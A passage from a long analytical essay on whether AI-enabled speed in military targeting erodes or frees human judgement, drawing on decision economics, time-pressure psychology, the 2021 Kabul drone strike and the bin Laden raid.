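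Another reply is that people still make the decisions. Global Security Review argues that speed and efficiency do not make AI independent. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, maintains that Israel's forces use AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of targeting, and that people later corroborate the information and legal advisers review it. These procedures matter if officers follow them, but critics already accept that a person reviews the target. They doubt that the person can learn enough in the time allowed, and the existence of a written procedure doesn't resolve that doubt.

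### What would have to be true

The argument from compressed time depends on several claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Software hides options that a commander would have wanted and that a human staff would have kept.
- Commands that receive more candidates fail to add reviewers or leave the surplus unapproved.
- People in a hurry accept wrong advice from a machine more often than they would make comparable mistakes alone.
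- A proper check takes up most of the time that the software saves.
- More time would let reviewers catch the errors. It would not help if they were consulting the same outdated database as the machine.
- Officers who refuse a recommendation expect worse treatment than officers who approve a bad one.

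## The case for using machine speed to give commanders more time

Some people want machines to do the searching, sorting and scheduling in minutes so that officers can spend longer on questions that need judgement, such as whether destroying a target is worth the harm. Advocates and critics of AI-enabled speed mostly expect a headquarters with faster software to make faster decisions, but people who hold this third view think commanders can choose not to.

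Much of the theory behind this view comes from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay is an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer.

### Prediction and judgement

They divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explained in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, that prediction in the statistical sense means filling in missing information from what is already known. This includes recognising a vehicle in a blurred image and estimating where it will be in an hour. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. They match the four parts to the steps of Boyd's loop, with prediction as orienting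 and judgement as deciding.

Lindsay uses the example of a rain forecast in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella. If the chance is 30 per cent, a person who finds a soaking five times as bad as carrying an umbrella should take one, and a person who finds it only twice as bad should not, though both accept the forecast. Similarly, two commanders can agree that a building is 90 per cent likely to be a command post and disagree about whether to bomb it.

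In economic terms, when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, increases the demand for butter. AI makes prediction easier, so good data and sound judgement should likewise become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in earlier automation. Engines took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital networks took over much of the work of collecting information. Each change strained other parts of the decision cycle and often created more work for people there. Guided weapons, for instance, let smaller forces do more, but those forces needed more complex command and control.

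Treating orientation as prediction leaves out much of what Boyd meant by it. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) offers a better distinction, taken from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, between puzzles and mysteries. Orientation contains both. Puzzles have a right answer that more data and computing power can help find, such as which known transmitter a radio signal came from. Mysteries involve things like intent and deception, and more data may not settle them.

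Pfaff illustrates this with an invented case. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. The soldiers wonder whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, perhaps an air-defence unit. They then use the model to search for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either explanation. The software detects a pattern that a tired analyst might have dismissed, and the soldiers have time to consider what it means.

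### When a machine can handle the whole decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay do not think every decision needs fresh human judgement. If people can state in advance what to do in each situation, and there is plenty of data for telling the situations apart, one act of judgement can cover thousands of cases. Their 2020 paper sorts military tasks on these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
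|---|---|---|
| **Judgement defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The top right cell, where the goal is clear but the data are poor, is the easiest to overlook, because a clear order can seem suitable for automation. For example, a system ordered to destroy every rocket launcher in a district may pick out a lorry if it was trained on few images of that launcher.

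War often fails to meet the conditions that suit machine learning. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* discusses eight of these conditions, from a list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include many comparable past examples, clear feedback on results, and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, the pattern a model has learned will go out of date sooner. Enemies can also change the problem on purpose once they learn what the software predicts well.

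Some of this scepticism is now dated. In the same article, Lindsay joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. In March 2026, he described in The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* how American planners used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort intelligence and help decide on targets and priorities. Setting priorities is close to what he and Goldfarb call judgement, so the case for human judgement can't depend on machines being unable to rank priorities. A stronger argument is that any ranking reflects somebody's values, and a commander has to answer for them.

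### More important, but not necessarily less hurried

In his article on Iran, Lindsay attributes the campaign to decades of practice in gathering intelligence, weighing options and assessing damage, and to the many people who keep those processes running. He thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement in Gaza probably caused more of the excessive civilian deaths than automation bias did. If he is right, replacing the software would leave much of the problem. This is a scholar's assessment in a short article, which doesn't measure the effect of each cause.

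Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument gives a reason to protect commanders' time, but it doesn't guarantee that people who become more important will get more time. They expect people throughout an armed force, including junior ones, to face more judgement calls. Each new prediction calls for another decision, which will leave commanders short of time and add to the shortage of reviewers that critics describe.

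The claim that AI frees people for judgement needs evidence from actual headquarters. Pfaff followed four years of experiments with AI-enabled targeting at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. He writes that staff in an AI-enabled process spend less time assembling a picture of the situation and more time testing their interpretation of it, deciding what matters and how much risk to accept. This is an informed observer's description, and a record of how officers spent their time would be stronger evidence.

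Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar gains in planning air strikes. They think software could produce a first schedule of aircraft and weapons in minutes, and that the whole stage, including review and revision, might take a few hours. Planners could then concentrate on individual missions and wider operational questions. But the tool they describe does not exist yet. They also count smaller staffs among the benefits, and officers who are moved to other jobs can't spend longer on review.

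They also warn that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless decision roles, responsibility for checking, and human oversight change with it. Goldfarb makes a similar point about business in *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, published by the IET, a British engineering institution. He says that companies too often use a machine to do one human task and leave the rest of the workflow as it was, so at best they do what they always did slightly better. Suppose a target list needs a general's approval, which is given only at a meeting at eight each morning. A tool that finishes the list at midnight instead of seven in the morning gains nothing by itself. To benefit from the earlier finish, the general could bring the meeting forward, let a deputy approve the simpler cases, or assign two officers to spend the night looking for reasons to remove targets.

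### A time budget

Suppose a commander has 60 minutes to decide on a strike. The staff spend 45 of them gathering facts, such as where the target is, who lives nearby and which aircraft are available, leaving the commander 15 minutes to deliberate. A new tool cuts the fact-gathering to 5 minutes.

| How the commander uses the saving | Assembling facts | Deliberation | Decision at |
|---|---|---|---|
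| No tool | 45 min | 15 min | minute 60 |
| All on speed | 5 min | 15 min | minute 20 |
| Half on each | 5 min | 35 min | minute 40 |
| All on deliberation | 5 min | 55 min | minute 60 |

These figures overstate the tool's benefit, because officers who gather facts by hand also learn which ones are unreliable. But even if the staff need 15 minutes to check the tool's output, the commander can still decide sooner than before, at minute 35, or deliberate longer, for 40 minutes.

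The tool helps most when the deadline is earlier. If the target will be out of reach after minute 30, staff without the tool finish assembling the facts 15 minutes too late, so the commander has no time to deliberate and must guess or let the target go. With the tool, the commander has 25 minutes to think, or 10 if the staff check the output first.

Whether commanders use the saving to act sooner or to think longer depends on the enemy's clock, orders from above and habit.

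How soon the enemy can act limits how much time commanders can gain from machine speed. A warship's crew facing a missile can gain almost none, and leaders who receive a nuclear warning may gain a few minutes at most. For a planned strike on a fixed building, commanders may have days to decide.

**Orders from above** can use up the time a tool saves even when the enemy is in no hurry. Suppose one commander and staff handle cases in turn, and the tool's output needs no checking. At three decisions an hour, each case gets 20 minutes, including 15 for deliberation, the same as before the tool arrived. At six an hour, deliberation falls to 5 minutes. Any rate above three leaves less time to think about each case than the old process did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure as a risk, since leaders who see software combine information quickly may underestimate the time and people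 that complex judgements need. Hegseth's demand for monthly figures on operational cycle time adds to the pressure, because a staff can improve that number by cutting deliberation.

Even without time pressure, commanders can decide too quickly out of habit, especially when a display looks complete. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that studies have found lower critical-thinking scores among people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools. This correlation may arise because weaker critical thinkers rely on the tools more. Still, 40 spare minutes help little unless someone uses them to telephone the unit that made the sighting, ask for another option or argue against the strike.

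Sometimes the best use of the extra time is rest. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can deplete. A commander whose judgement is flagging can take on less work, pass some of the analysis to a machine, or step away to sleep.

### Whether competition will use up the time

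People in both other camps doubt that commanders will keep the time they save. Advocates of speed point out that the enemy can use that time too. A commander who deliberates for another 40 minutes gives the enemy 40 more minutes to move, make repairs or fire. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American officials valued Maven because quickly choosing and rechoosing targets let them strike continuously and keep Iranian forces from recovering. For those officials, pausing to think would have given up part of that advantage.

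Critics concerned about human control draw on history. In *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, Jones and Kinsella (2026) place the AI used in Iran in a long line of technologies that armed forces valued for their speed. Commanders have often used equipment designed to make operators' work easier to demand more from them. Researchers who study complex workplaces see this as a general pattern, in which organisations push every improvement to its limit.

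More time to deliberate also does little about Talbert's triage trap, in which software has already removed the alternatives. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that the way a decision-support system frames a choice may undermine careful judgement.

Supporters of the third view have a good answer to the argument from competition, which is that it applies only where the enemy can exploit the delay. Many headquarters routines have no deadline set by the enemy. If software cut the 72-hour air tasking cycle by 24 hours, planners could spend 12 of those hours on review and still respond 12 hours sooner. Even in a direct contest, a commander only has to act before the enemy does. A side that can decide in 20 minutes, against an enemy that needs 60, can deliberate for another half hour and still act first. That margin disappears if the enemy buys equally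 fast tools.

Pfaff goes further and argues that decision advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not just deciding faster. On this view, an hour spent discovering that the armoured vehicles are a decoy may be worth more than three quick attacks on them. The claim is plausible, but it depends on officers finding such errors when they have the time.

The historical objection is harder to answer. Commanders who received faster equipment could have kept some of the time it saved, but they often asked for more work instead. Supporters can reply that commanders can change quotas, staff numbers and approval rules, since these are orders, and that safeguards could reserve time for review. But a commander who insists on an hour's review before every planned strike will hit fewer targets that day, and will have to persuade superiors who count targets that the review was worth the delay.

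## What time pressure does to judgement, and when experience makes up for it

Advocates and critics of AI-enabled speed disagree about whether people decide worse when they have less time. Psychologists have studied this for half a century, mostly by asking students to choose between gambles, but also by interviewing fire officers, testing naval crews and scoring the moves of chess grandmasters. People are usually somewhat less accurate in simple choices when they are rushed. Those who have faced the same kind of situation many times lose less accuracy, but they still lose some.

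### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists call this pattern the speed-accuracy trade-off, and they often describe it with the drift-diffusion model. For example, a radar operator may have to decide whether a contact is a missile or a bird. Each sweep adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. The operator keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for a missile and falls with evidence for a bird. The operator reports a missile when the total reaches +a and a bird when it reaches −a.

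The threshold a is therefore the amount of evidence the operator demands before answering. The evidence rate v is how fast the total moves, on average, towards the right answer, and the noise s is how much it jumps about on the way. Two formulas follow:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. In the table, the noise is 1 and the units of time are arbitrary.

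| Operator | Evidence rate v | Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no aid | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| Hurried, no aid | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Careful, with aid | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.75 |
| Less careful, with aid | 2 | 0.75 | 95% | 0.34 |
| Hurried, with aid | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |

An aid that doubles the evidence rate, perhaps by cleaning up the radar picture, makes a careful operator both faster and more accurate. An operator who accepts the old accuracy of 95 per cent can answer in a quarter of the old time. But if superiors use the aid to justify demanding instant answers, accuracy drops to 88 per cent, which is worse than a careful operator achieves without the aid. All three views of AI-enabled speed fit these formulas, and their supporters differ mainly about how commanders will set the threshold once the evidence improves.

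The model describes simple two-way choices in which evidence arrives at a steady rate. But a commander must also think of the options, can send a drone for another look, and faces an enemy who may change the situation in the meantime. The model also assumes that the evidence points the right way on average. If the aid has misread a contact, v is negative, and a careful operator who relies on the aid is wrong more often than a hasty one. With v at −2 and the threshold at 1.5, the operator gives the right answer about once in 400 tries.

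### What people do when the clock is short

Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, gave 36 people pairs of gambles and 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between them. Both gambles in a pair had the same average payout over many plays, but one was riskier. With only 8 seconds, people chose the safer gamble more often. They also spent more of their time looking at how much they might lose and how likely that was, whereas with 32 seconds they preferred to look at the possible winnings.

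This experiment measured a change in people's attention and preferences, not a rise in errors, since neither gamble was the wrong answer. How the same change would affect an air-defence officer is hard to predict, because attention to losses could make one officer fire to protect the ship and another hold fire in case the aircraft is an airliner.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, tested which method of choosing works best when time runs out. They simulated ten rules on a computer, running each on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The most thorough rule weights every feature of every option by its importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Staffs do much the same when they score courses of action against a list of criteria. A cruder rule, elimination by aspects, rejects every option that falls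 below a minimum on the most important feature, then moves to the next feature, and so on, until one option remains.

Payne and colleagues counted time in elementary mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and cut the calculation off after 50, 100 or 150 of them. They scored accuracy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for the thorough rule with unlimited time. With only 50 steps, the thorough rule fell to about 0.2 in one kind of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average. The thorough rule tended to run out of steps before reaching all the options. They concluded that under severe pressure it is better to look roughly at all the options than carefully at a few. A commander cannot do this when the screen shows one building in detail and no alternatives, as in Talbert's triage trap.

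People adapted roughly in the way that had worked best in the simulation. In a second study, 16 students chose among four gambles, sometimes with no time limit and sometimes within 15 seconds. The figures were hidden in on-screen boxes that opened when a student moved the cursor over them. Under pressure the students opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also focused a little more on the most likely outcome and shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time. Accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48 overall, but by the second half of the session the students did about as well in 15 seconds as with unlimited time.

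Ten other students had 25 seconds. They read faster and may have ignored a little of the information, but they kept their usual method and their overall accuracy did not suffer. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under pressure first speed up, then ignore the less important information, and only then change how they choose. This hypothesis is drawn from two small groups of undergraduates, but it suggests that moderate pressure may do little harm, and that practice can remove much of the harm from severe pressure when the problems closely resemble each other.

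Deliberation can also do more harm than good. *When time is money*, a later paper on the same theme, covers choices in which every extra second reduces the reward. People who tried to be accurate had lower expected earnings than people who tried to save effort. A commander whose target is about to leave faces this kind of choice.

### Haste, risk and stress

Researchers disagree on whether time pressure makes people take more risks or fewer. The experiments in *Tempus fugit* found that it had no effect on risk-taking when people could only gain, and made them more cautious when they could only lose. When both were possible, people became more afraid of losing and keener to win, depending on how the choice was worded. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues pooled 213 results from 83 papers in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* because the findings conflicted so much.

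Dror, Busemeyer and Basola offer one explanation for why time pressure can make people look reckless in one experiment and cautious in another. Models in the drift-diffusion family predict that hurried people will gamble more often when the risk is high and less often when it is low. In these models, time pressure lowers the threshold of evidence at which people decide, which brings every choice closer to a coin toss. Someone who would normally refuse a bad gamble nine times in ten might refuse it only seven times in ten when hurried, and would also turn down more of the good ones.

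Stress and lack of time are separate problems, since an officer under shellfire may have an hour to decide and one in a quiet operations room may have ten seconds. Starcke and Brand (2012) point out in *Decision-making under stress* that sound decisions depend on parts of the brain that are sensitive to stress. Shields et al. (2016) cite experiments in which stressed people fell back on habit and took more risks, but note that other research suggests the opposite. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, describe similarly inconsistent findings on working memory, self-control and mental flexibility.

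Later findings on stress are mixed. According to *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, a 2024 paper, stress may either hinder people from learning from their results or sharpen their attention and help them learn faster. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent sign that stress makes people choose a small reward now over a larger one later. These findings do not support a general claim that stressed officers decide badly. For a commander, the tendency to fall back on habit probably matters most, and whether it does harm depends on how well the habit suits the situation.

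### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

These laboratory tasks give people a list of options, and the psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know what experienced people do without one. For a US Army study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters who had commanded at fires and averaged 23 years' experience. Each described one difficult, unusual incident from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the options were at each point where the commander could have acted differently, and why the commander chose as they did.

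They examined 156 such points. In fewer than 12 per cent did they find any sign that the commander had compared two or more options. In over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and had known the typical response. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Mattingsdal (2026), in *Assessing Military Professionals’ Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions*, sets out the model in two parts, assessing the situation and then testing an action in imagination. In practice it runs roughly like this:

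1. The commander notices cues and recognises a familiar kind of situation.
2. With the recognition come expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which goals are realistic, and a typical action.
3. The commander imagines carrying out that action here.
4. If it seems to work, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and if no adjustment helps, tries the next most typical action in the same way.

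Suppose a column of vehicles comes under fire from a wood. The company commander recognises an ambush, expects more fire from the far side of the road, and thinks of driving straight through. She pictures the lead vehicle getting stuck at a narrow bridge, so she sends the column across a field instead. She has considered one plan and one change to it, perhaps in ten seconds. If the fire she expected from the far side doesn't come, she should question whether this is an ambush.

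In the 2004 essay *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making*, Roth, a Norwegian naval commander, complained that military training relied almost entirely on formally comparing options, while doctrine expected intuition to appear by itself in wartime.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of their fireground study. The interviews record how commanders remembered deciding, and introspection can be biased. To avoid leading the commanders towards the answer the researchers wanted, the interviewers probed first for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when they found none. The researchers also had to infer many of the decision points, because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives. The study's percentages describe how the commanders decided and don't measure how often they were right.

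Naval officers seem to work in a similar way. In 1993 Kaempf, Wolf and Miller analysed how a warship's captain and tactical action officer make decisions in the combat information centre, the room from which they fight the ship. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report the results in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. When the officers were assessing a situation, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had met before. In another 12 per cent they built a story to explain unfamiliar events. When they chose what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic in 94 per cent of cases, guided by the rules of engagement. That figure is high partly because planners ashore had written many of the tactics in advance.

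### Seeing the situation correctly

Commanders who act on recognition depend heavily on situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what it is likely to do next. The experienced crews that Morrison and colleagues describe sometimes lost it in simulations with little time and many ambiguous contacts. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or credited one aircraft with something another had done. Some decided early whether a contact was a threat and kept to that view whatever they learned afterwards. A crew that makes these mistakes can choose a tactic that suits the situation it believes it is in but not the actual one.

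The US Navy programme behind this research built a display to reduce such errors. It showed an aircraft's past course and height, so crews didn't have to remember them, and listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat. The designers chose not to automate the decision or filter the data heavily. Eight expert crews each ran two scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they sent fewer messages to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

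The display resembles the aid in the diffusion example, which raises the evidence rate and leaves the threshold to the operator. The trial was small, with eight crews in a simulator, and Morrison and colleagues could not tell which parts of the display had helped. Still, the crews improved because they perceived the situation better in the same time, without a machine recommending actions for them to approve.

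### How much haste costs an expert

An early chess study gives only weak support to the idea, which many readers have taken from Klein's work, that time pressure hardly affects a true expert. Klein and two colleagues compared three chess masters with three weaker players and found that only the weaker players did worse in fast games than in slow ones. Six players are too few to prove much, and the human judge who scored the moves could not tell the two groups apart even in slow games.

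*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) repeated the comparison with far stronger players and used a chess program to score them. (Michael Vidulich works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.) The study covered 20 grandmasters who had played the same opponents at the same Dutch event in both slow games, averaging 3 minutes a move, and fast games, averaging 7.5 seconds. The score was the average amount a player gave away per move, measured in pawns. It rose from 0.20 in the slow games to 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players got worse.

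Their other study covered seven world champions in eleven championship matches. Each player had 150 minutes to divide freely among the first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slow ones, because the champions moved quickly when the position was easy. Just before move 40, when time was running out, the quick moves became much worse. After move 40, with fresh time, the players slowed down and their errors fell.

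A champion's thirty-second move could therefore be excellent or dreadful, depending on whether the player chose to move fast or was forced to. The same probably holds for officers reviewing targets, so the average time per decision is a poor guide to quality. A quota can also cut the time for hard cases by more than it cuts the total. Suppose an officer has 100 minutes for ten cases, eight of them easy. If each easy case takes 2 minutes, 42 minutes remain for each of the two hard ones. If a superior halves the total to 50 minutes and the easy cases still need 2 minutes each, the hard ones get 17 minutes each, a cut of about 60 per cent.

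Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition can't be the main basis of expertise. This only partly counts against Klein's model, which also includes mental simulation, because a chess player with seven seconds has little time to simulate. His model also does well in familiar situations. In an experiment by Moxley and colleagues, reviewed by Vidulich and Tsang, stronger players stuck with the first move they thought of 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent in hard ones. Experts also keep most of their lead when everybody has to hurry. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics*, a 2025 study of college basketball players, found that pressure made both experts and novices less accurate, though the experts held up relatively well.

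Chess is an imperfect comparison for war because players can see everything they need on the board, so more thinking nearly always helps them. A commander who spends longer considering the same unclear information may gain nothing and may lose the target.

Recent studies of officers do not fill the gap. Mattingsdal asked 225 Norwegian military personnel, with an average age of 26, to rate eleven common claims about good decisions that Klein had collected in order to question. The answers fell loosely into two groups, one about planning and the other about analysis and evidence. The survey measured beliefs and did not test how anyone decides under pressure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with West Point cadets, but it is more about machine advice than time pressure.

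### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman made his name documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the cues people see reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

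Military settings differ a good deal on both counts.

| Task | Do the cues predict what follows? | Practice with prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Mostly, because its flight obeys physics | Plenty, in simulators |
| Telling an attacking aircraft from an airliner | Less well, because radar doesn't show intent | Some in simulators, little in reality |
| Reacting to an ambush | Fairly well, until the enemy changes methods | Frequent, in exercises |
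| Judging from video whether a driver is a fighter | Poorly, because fighters try to look like civilians | Little, because analysts may never learn who he was |
| Judging whether a nuclear warning is real | Nobody knows | Only drills and false alarms |

Simulators can supply the practice, but they teach the cues that their designers thought of. Commanders can match patterns only if they have dealt with many similar incidents, and major incidents are too rare and too varied for that, according to guidance from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. A single past success may even mislead a commander. This may have happened to the captain of the USS Vincennes, who, according to Roth, responded to an airliner in July 1988 with the approach that had worked against Iranian fighters in April.

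### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Three days after the bombing, they followed such a car by drone for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a place that analysts associated with Islamic State, and they mistook the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives. A drone fired a missile at the car as he arrived home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

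The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and attributed it to communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily have missed this at the time.

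The analysts mistook what they saw for a familiar situation, a bomber preparing an attack. In Klein's model, a failed expectation should make people think again. But hardly anything Ahmadi did could have contradicted the analysts' story, because a bomber and an aid worker on his rounds would both stop at several buildings, pick up passengers and load heavy containers. Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions held, since the cues were weak and few analysts can have watched many car bombs being prepared and then learned whether they had been right.

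The crew's fear that the car would soon reach the airport put time pressure on the final decision. Before that, the analysts had plenty of time, but more hours of the same footage only gave them more ambiguous evidence, which they kept counting towards the wrong conclusion. A different kind of evidence, such as the name of the driver's employer, would have helped more than another eight hours of watching.

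In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) lists the strike among failures of AI-assisted targeting and writes that operators relied on faulty automated cues. That claim remains unconfirmed. Said's public findings concerned how people had interpreted what they saw, and people can misinterpret a video feed even when no AI is involved.

### What this means for the three views

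The case for faster decisions is strongest where cues are regular and crews have drilled for years, as in missile defence. A tool that makes the situation clearer there can improve both speed and accuracy. There is less reason to expect experienced commanders to decide just as well at a faster tempo, since some of the world's best chess players played worse when they had less time.

The evidence best supports the critics on unfamiliar cases and on quotas, which take time from the hardest decisions first. It gives less support to the idea that a decision made in seconds involves no real judgement. An air-defence officer who has practised an interception a thousand times may exercise more judgement in ten seconds than an analyst does in a day of watching a stranger's car.

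The proposal to spend saved time on deliberation fits what grandmasters do when they can divide their time freely. But the time has to go to the hard cases, and to getting new evidence instead of reviewing the old. Officers also have to recognise the hard cases, which they learn to do by handling many easy ones. If software takes over the routine cases, the next generation of commanders may have more time to think but less experience to draw on. CREST adds that having no deadline can itself do harm, because commanders feel less need to commit themselves while the situation gets worse, and that they are most tempted to wait when every option looks bad.

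## Choosing when every option is bad

Psychologists call a choice a least-worst decision when the person making it expects serious harm from every option, including doing nothing. Much of the research comes from a small group around Laurence Alison of the University of Liverpool, Neil Shortland of the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Nicola Power of Lancaster University. They worked first with police officers and firefighters, and later with soldiers. They repeatedly found experienced people who knew they had to act, thought hard, and still acted too late or not at all. If many military commanders do the same, they will waste some of the time that AI saves them.

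### Why scoring and recognition both fail

These choices tend to arise in critical incidents, which *Choice and Consequence* (Shortland, Alison and colleagues, 2020) defines as rare events in which demand exceeds resources, the stakes are high, and the situation changes in ways that make clear predictions difficult. CREST gives an example from emergency work in which gunmen have attacked a railway station and may come back. If the commander outside sends in responders, the gunmen may shoot them. If she keeps them out, more of the wounded may bleed to death.

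Shortland, Alison and Barrett-Pink describe military doctrine as centred on identifying options, evaluating them and choosing the best. Suppose enemy fire from a house has trapped a platoon, and the law would permit either storming the house or bombing it. Storming it would probably kill two soldiers and no civilians. Bombing it would kill no soldiers but would probably kill five civilians. If the staff count a soldier's death as twice as bad as a civilian's, storming has a harm score of 4 and bombing 5, so they should storm. If they count it as three times as bad, storming scores 6, so they should bomb. The answer changes when a soldier's death counts as 2.5 times as bad. The hard part of the decision is choosing this weight, after which the scoring is easy.

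Recognition works only if a familiar action comes to mind, and Shortland and Alison's group argue that many critical incidents resemble nothing in the commander's experience. Even when one does come to mind, the commander imagines it ending terribly, rejects it, tries another and finds the same, with no obvious point to stop. *Decisional Conflict*, a chapter from a book on soldiers' choices, concludes that neither method satisfactorily explains these decisions. Such decisions occur at every level, from a president considering force in Syria to a soldier deciding whether to shoot.

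### How thinking turns into inertia

Claudia van den Heuvel, Alison and Jonathan Crego developed a model of how these decisions should go, called SAFE-T after its phases. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place of Geopolitically Sensitive Threats* (Alison, Palasinski and colleagues, 2018) describes the phases and the pressures that interrupt them. The right-hand column below lists typical failures.

| Phase | What the commander should do | How it goes wrong |
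|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Use the available intelligence to work out what is happening and where it might lead | Keeps asking for reports that will not arrive or would not change the choice |
| Plan formulation | Develop explanations of the situation and weigh possible actions against them | Goes over the same options again, or refers the choice to someone else |
| Plan execution | Commit people and equipment, and contain the incident | Settles on a plan but never gives the order |
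| Team learning | Take in feedback and keep the lessons | Applies the lesson of one incident to another that only looks similar |

The first three phases match Boyd's loop fairly closely, and Shortland, Alison and Barrett-Pink think the model's main contribution is its account of how people get stuck. Going back from planning to assessment makes sense if something new has turned up. In *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, Power and Alison (2019) use the term decision inertia for when a commander keeps assessing the situation, generating options and evaluating them, even though no more useful information is available, until the chance to act has gone. Decision inertia differs from avoiding the choice, because people caught in the loop are acutely aware of what will happen if they fail to decide.

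A small calculation shows when waiting makes sense. A commander must send a rescue party by one of two roads. One road will cost 4 lives and the other 10, and she has no idea which is which, so choosing now costs 7 on average. Each ten minutes of delay costs one more life. If a drone can identify the safer road in 20 minutes, waiting for it costs 4 + 2 = 6 lives, and she should wait. If no drone is coming, 20 minutes of reconsidering the same map costs 7 + 2 = 9. (Thinking alone can sometimes turn up a third road, so deliberating without new facts isn't always useless.)

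An observer who knows only that a commander didn't act can't tell whether the commander was patient or inert. The observer also needs to know what the commander could still have learned by waiting, which is hard to establish in most studies of inertia.

### The model applied to the bin Laden raid

Alison, Palasinski and colleagues applied SAFE-T to ten well-known incidents, picked from 45 they had found in official documents and press reports. One was the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, a military decision made with an unusually long time to think.

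In August 2010, CIA officers traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They watched it for months without confirming who lived there. Advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent.

Every plan had a serious drawback. Bombing would spare American troops, but it could kill the women and children in the compound and leave no proof of who had died. A raid could provide that proof, but soldiers might die or end up fighting Pakistani forces. Waiting might bring better evidence, but it might also let the man leave. Some officials also remembered the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. In SAFE-T, such historical analogies are a possible source of delay.

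President Obama approved the raid on 29 April. One helicopter crashed in the compound, but the planners had included reserve aircraft, a containment measure in SAFE-T's terms, and the team completed the mission.

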